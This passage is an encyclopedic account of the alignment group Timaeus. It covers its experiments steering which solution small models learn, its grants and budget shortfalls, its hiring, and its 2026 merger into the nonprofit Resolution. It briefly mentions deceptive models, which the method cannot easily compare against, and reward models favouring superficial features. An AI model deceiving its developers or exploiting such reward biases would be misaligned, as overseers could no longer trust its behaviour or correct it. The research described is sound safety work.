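The strings with surplus closing brackets raised the LLC of the nesting solution and barely changed that of the counting solution. As predicted, all 100 models learned to count. The other set lowered the LLC of both solutions, the nesting solution's more, although Wang and Murfet had expected it to raise the LLC of the counting solution. More models did learn to check nesting, but not for the reason they had expected. They suggested that their changes to the data may have been too large for the equation, which is exact only for tiny changes.

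The task is a small version of the problem in Timaeus's position paper, where a crude rule competes with the one the developer intended. Steering models towards the crude rule worked every time, but steering them towards the intended one only partly worked. The method also required measuring trained examples of both solutions, and a developer worried about deception might have no deceptive model to use for comparison.

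In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet returned to the 3-million-parameter language model and changed how much repeated sequences counted in training. Induction heads hardly formed when these sequences counted for nothing, and formed sooner when they counted for two or four times as much as usual. The measurements needed for this took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, though Wang and Murfet expected that ratio to fall for larger models.

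Hoogland wrote in his close-out that *Patterning* "targets reward-model biases". Reward models score a system's answers during training and can favour superficial features such as length. The January 2026 preprint discusses these biases only as a possible application, and Wang and Murfet said the connection between their measurements and safety needed further study.

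## Funding, staff, the Melbourne partnership and the merger

Timaeus's first money came from regrantors on Manifund, people who choose which projects to fund from a budget the platform gives them. In 2023 Hoogland's team asked for six months of funding to find out whether developmental interpretability was a workable research programme. The team had no other money at the time, but said in its proposal that it had sent similar, broader applications to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), two grant programmes that support work on AI risk.

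Four regrantors gave a total of $143,200. Evan Hubinger gave the most, followed by smaller amounts from Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Timaeus reported a first grant of $142,000 when it launched, and in early 2025 it said its initial budget had been $145,000. The differences are unexplained but small enough to come from rounding or a late donation.

Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and Kidd co-directed the programme. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) considered this regranting at its best, because any donor could see that Hubinger was an expert, but only Hubinger knew from experience what Hoogland was like to work with. Richardson also liked the plan because hardly anyone had applied SLT to alignment before, the team had set out its reasoning and a six-month schedule in detail, and the research might achieve a lot if its boldest claims were true,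 even if that was unlikely.

Richardson joined Manifund after the grant, so these may not be the regrantors' reasons. The article was also an appeal for donations to fund the next round of regranting. Hubinger's support is weaker evidence of how the plan looked to outsiders because of the closeness that gave him his information.

Hoogland told Manifund that the money let the team start months earlier than it otherwise could have. Because the grant was public, other funders could see who was backing the work and why, and he was "pretty sure" this helped Timaeus get its later grants. Richardson thought the later money would probably have come anyway.

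The next grants were larger. In its table for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $426,000 for Timaeus through its own process and $29,400 through Lightspeed, which had a separate panel. Lightspeed divided its grants into two tranches, and the whole $29,400 was in the second. The total was $455,400, all from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Richardson's figure of $500,000 from SFF is probably this total rounded up.

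Six people advised SFF in that round. Each estimated how much good each applicant could do with more money, and an algorithm then let them take turns allocating funds. SFF designed the system to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so a large grant does not mean the whole panel was convinced.

The same table lists $20,000 for the organisers of the 2023 SLT summit and $50,900 from Lightspeed for "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", presumably the work of Liam Carroll, who later joined Timaeus.

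### The shortfall of 2024

By mid-2024 Timaeus had raised $800,000 from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. If Tallinn paid the recommended sums in full, more than half of that came from him. The money would last until 1 January 2025. Timaeus asked Manifund for another $670,000 to spend over eight months.

| Planned spending | Amount |
|---|---|
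| Researchers and research assistants (3.4 full-time posts) | $355,000 |
| Core team and support staff (1.8 full-time posts) | $145,000 |
| Fees to the charity that held its grants, and a reserve | $85,000 |
| Computing | $55,000 |
| Travel and retreats | $30,000 |

Three-quarters of the budget was for staff and only 8% for computing, although several projects were to use models with billions of parameters. The Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit that advises on AI policy, was sharing the cost of some of the work.

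Donors gave $80,680, about 12% of what Timaeus wanted. Austin Chen approved the grant for Manifund and said that Timaeus had been one of the projects Manifund's regrantors were most excited about the year before. He was not concerned about Adam Gleave's ties to the team, because Manifund lets people with a conflict of interest recommend grants if they disclose it. The team then started with the last of its four proposed projects, the test based on a model's internals.

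The shortage ended in January 2025, when Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants for operating expenses. The grants totaled $1,557,000, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). The only published reason for them is that the research "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment."

A month later Timaeus reported 2025 funding of about $2.5 million, about 17 times its initial budget. Hoogland has said that SFF and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also provided money after the shortfall. AISI therefore funded some of Timaeus's work while also collaborating on it.

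### Staff and pay

Timaeus launched with four people. It had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff in mid-2024 and eight people in February 2025, when it was advertising four more posts and expected to grow to as many as 12.

Timaeus was looking for a research lead, two research scientists and a research engineer, with salaries of $70,000 to $140,000 a year depending on experience and location. Applicants needed some familiarity with its research but not deep knowledge of SLT. The engineer would help run experiments on models with up to roughly 100 billion parameters.

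Timaeus relied heavily on work samples to choose staff, and paid applicants to do one or two four-hour exercises that imitated the job. Successful candidates also had a half-hour call with Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, then a technical interview with members of the team and sometimes one more conversation. Timaeus had been remote-first since its launch, but it now planned to open an office in Berkeley or London within six months and to sponsor visas.

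Research lead was the most demanding of the four posts. It required a doctorate or equivalent experience, a strong publication record and a history of leading projects. The lead would design new lines of research and mentor the other researchers. A year earlier, Timaeus had said that a lack of such people was its main constraint. Timaeus already knew the most senior researcher who joined in 2025 well.

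### The partnership with Melbourne

Until then, Murfet, who had set the research agenda, worked at Melbourne. His group concentrated on theory and Timaeus on applications, but the two wrote many papers together, and Murfet was the senior author on many of these. For instance, Edmund Lau of Melbourne and Zach Furman of Timaeus wrote the paper on estimating the LLC at larger scales. Hoogland and George Wang of Timaeus worked with Murfet and Susan Wei of Melbourne on the study of developmental stages.

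Timaeus also gained staff through the collaboration. Carroll and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts were independent researchers when they worked on the transformer study, and by mid-2024 both had positions at Timaeus while also working elsewhere. Hoogland could see how people worked before he hired them, as Hubinger had seen how Hoogland worked before funding him.

Under this arrangement, Timaeus depended on a professor who also had a university job. That changed in early 2025, when Murfet gave up a tenured post to become director of research at Timaeus, as he confirms in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. Hoogland remained executive director. Timaeus now employed the mathematician whose idea it had been founded to pursue, and the founders of its successor would use his reputation, more than anything else about Timaeus, to attract other theorists.

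### The merger

In June 2026 Timaeus joined with researchers from AISI's alignment team to start a new nonprofit. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, took the same role there. He had earlier helped to establish the use of human feedback in training at OpenAI, and had led teams at DeepMind that built its first large language models. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau also came from AISI, and Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. More researchers from both organisations followed.

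In its launch announcement, Resolution listed Hoogland as a member of the founding team but gave him no title. The heads of its research areas were to report to Irving, so Hoogland was no longer running the organisation that carried on Timaeus's work. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the other co-founder of Timaeus, was not on the list.

The new organisation was called Sequent for its first two weeks, until its founders discovered that a former colleague had launched a formal verification company with the same name about a month before them. Irving gave two reasons for the new name, Resolution, in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Resolution is a standard method of generating proofs in logic, and the resolution of singularities was Watanabe's main tool in developing SLT.

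In arguing for the merger, the founders wrote that several nonprofits, including Timaeus, were working on the theory of alignment, but none had yet affected how developers build the largest models. They thought superintelligence might arrive within a few years, leaving small groups little time to change this.

They also expected research areas to fill gaps in one another. SLT might show when to intervene in training and which aspects of a model's behaviour could be changed then, but not what the behaviour should be. Scalable oversight, Irving's field, is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, for example by having two systems debate in front of a judge. It could provide guidance on what the behaviour should be, but its researchers need to know which habits a model is likely to pick up in training. If separate organisations exchanged ideas only every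 six months, they would have few chances to combine them before superintelligence arrived.

This was a step back from building an organisation around one theory. Hoogland and his co-founders now accepted that SLT "cannot itself provide the full picture". They cited the existing collaboration between Timaeus and AISI as a main reason to expect a combined group to do better, but only one of the two joint projects had led to a published paper.

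The strongest practical reason for being large was automation. The founders wanted AI systems to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, which takes good engineers and a lot of computing power. AI companies might also refuse to share their best models with an outside group that lacked strong security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. Raising money for one organisation is also easier than raising it for a dozen.

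Resolution planned to give each research director wide control over hiring, culture and the choice of problems, to keep some of the advantages of small teams. It would be based in Berkeley, with some staff in London and Melbourne, and aimed to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. That schedule was slow, given that the founders thought they might have only two or three years to influence the largest models.

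The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and Coefficient Giving offered $160 million. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the $160 million, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. A small part of the firm sum is for grants to other groups. The firm sum alone is more than 40 times what Timaeus had for 2025, though it may have to last longer than a year.

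Resolution said it would pay well above the norms for nonprofits and universities, though it could not match the equity that leading AI companies offer. It would spend heavily on computing but not train large models itself.

Resolution's founders chose to stay outside the AI companies, partly so that they could speak out if alignment proved too difficult, and partly because they thought most safety research there had narrowed to a few experimental approaches. Resolution depends on a single funder for now, Coefficient Giving, but hopes to bring in others once it has results to show.

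### Doubts about automation and size

Timaeus had been counting on automated research since at least February 2025, when it predicted that it would begin to see significant benefits that year in both theory and experiments. By the founders' later account, this was about right for experiments, since they dated the rapid improvement in coding agents to late 2025. Theory took longer, and their main example was an AI system's disproof in May 2026 of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about points in a plane.

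In the launch announcement, the founders said they were "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems involved were not trying to deceive anyone. Besides proving clearly stated theorems and running well-specified experiments, researchers must decide which ones are worth the effort, and the founders thought that models were still well behind the best human researchers at this kind of judgement. They suggested that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. Mistakes in such judgement are hard to catch because the work that follows can be correct at every step.

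The founders planned to check theory and experiment against each other, so that errors missed by one might show up in the other. They accepted that their theories would describe simplified versions of real systems, so even a flawless proof could mislead them about the real ones. They also said they wanted to pursue many approaches to alignment at once because they knew of no single approach that was highly likely to succeed.

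The founders also acknowledged that experienced alignment researchers were scarce and that Resolution might make it harder for other new groups to find them. They did not plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentoring, and feared this might reduce the opportunities for newcomers. Hoogland had entered the field through such mentoring, and Timaeus had mentored newcomers through MATS and two similar programmes.

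Jeremy Gillen, Scott Garrabrant and three other researchers joined Resolution and formed a team to work on agent foundations, which seeks a basic theory of minds and how they make decisions. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen wrote that he had worried that an organisation devoted to automating alignment research might make AI more capable in general, and so shorten the time left to make it safe. His best guess was that Resolution would just make good use of existing models, but he did not want the team's arrival to count as a "moral or technical endorsement" of everything else done there.

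Gillen was also unsure how much AI would speed up his team's work, though he thought it worth trying. He expected most safety research, including his own, to be of little use if superintelligence came soon, and he generally gave higher priority to delaying superintelligence. This is a serious disagreement with the launch announcement, whose main argument for building a large organisation quickly was the short time available. His team also differs from the founders in planning to take on interns and junior researchers later.

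The most sceptical view came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. He and Irving debated at a conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) published a record of the discussion in *Transcript* that November. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or any close to them, probably can't align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, even an organisation many times the size of Timaeus would not be enough.
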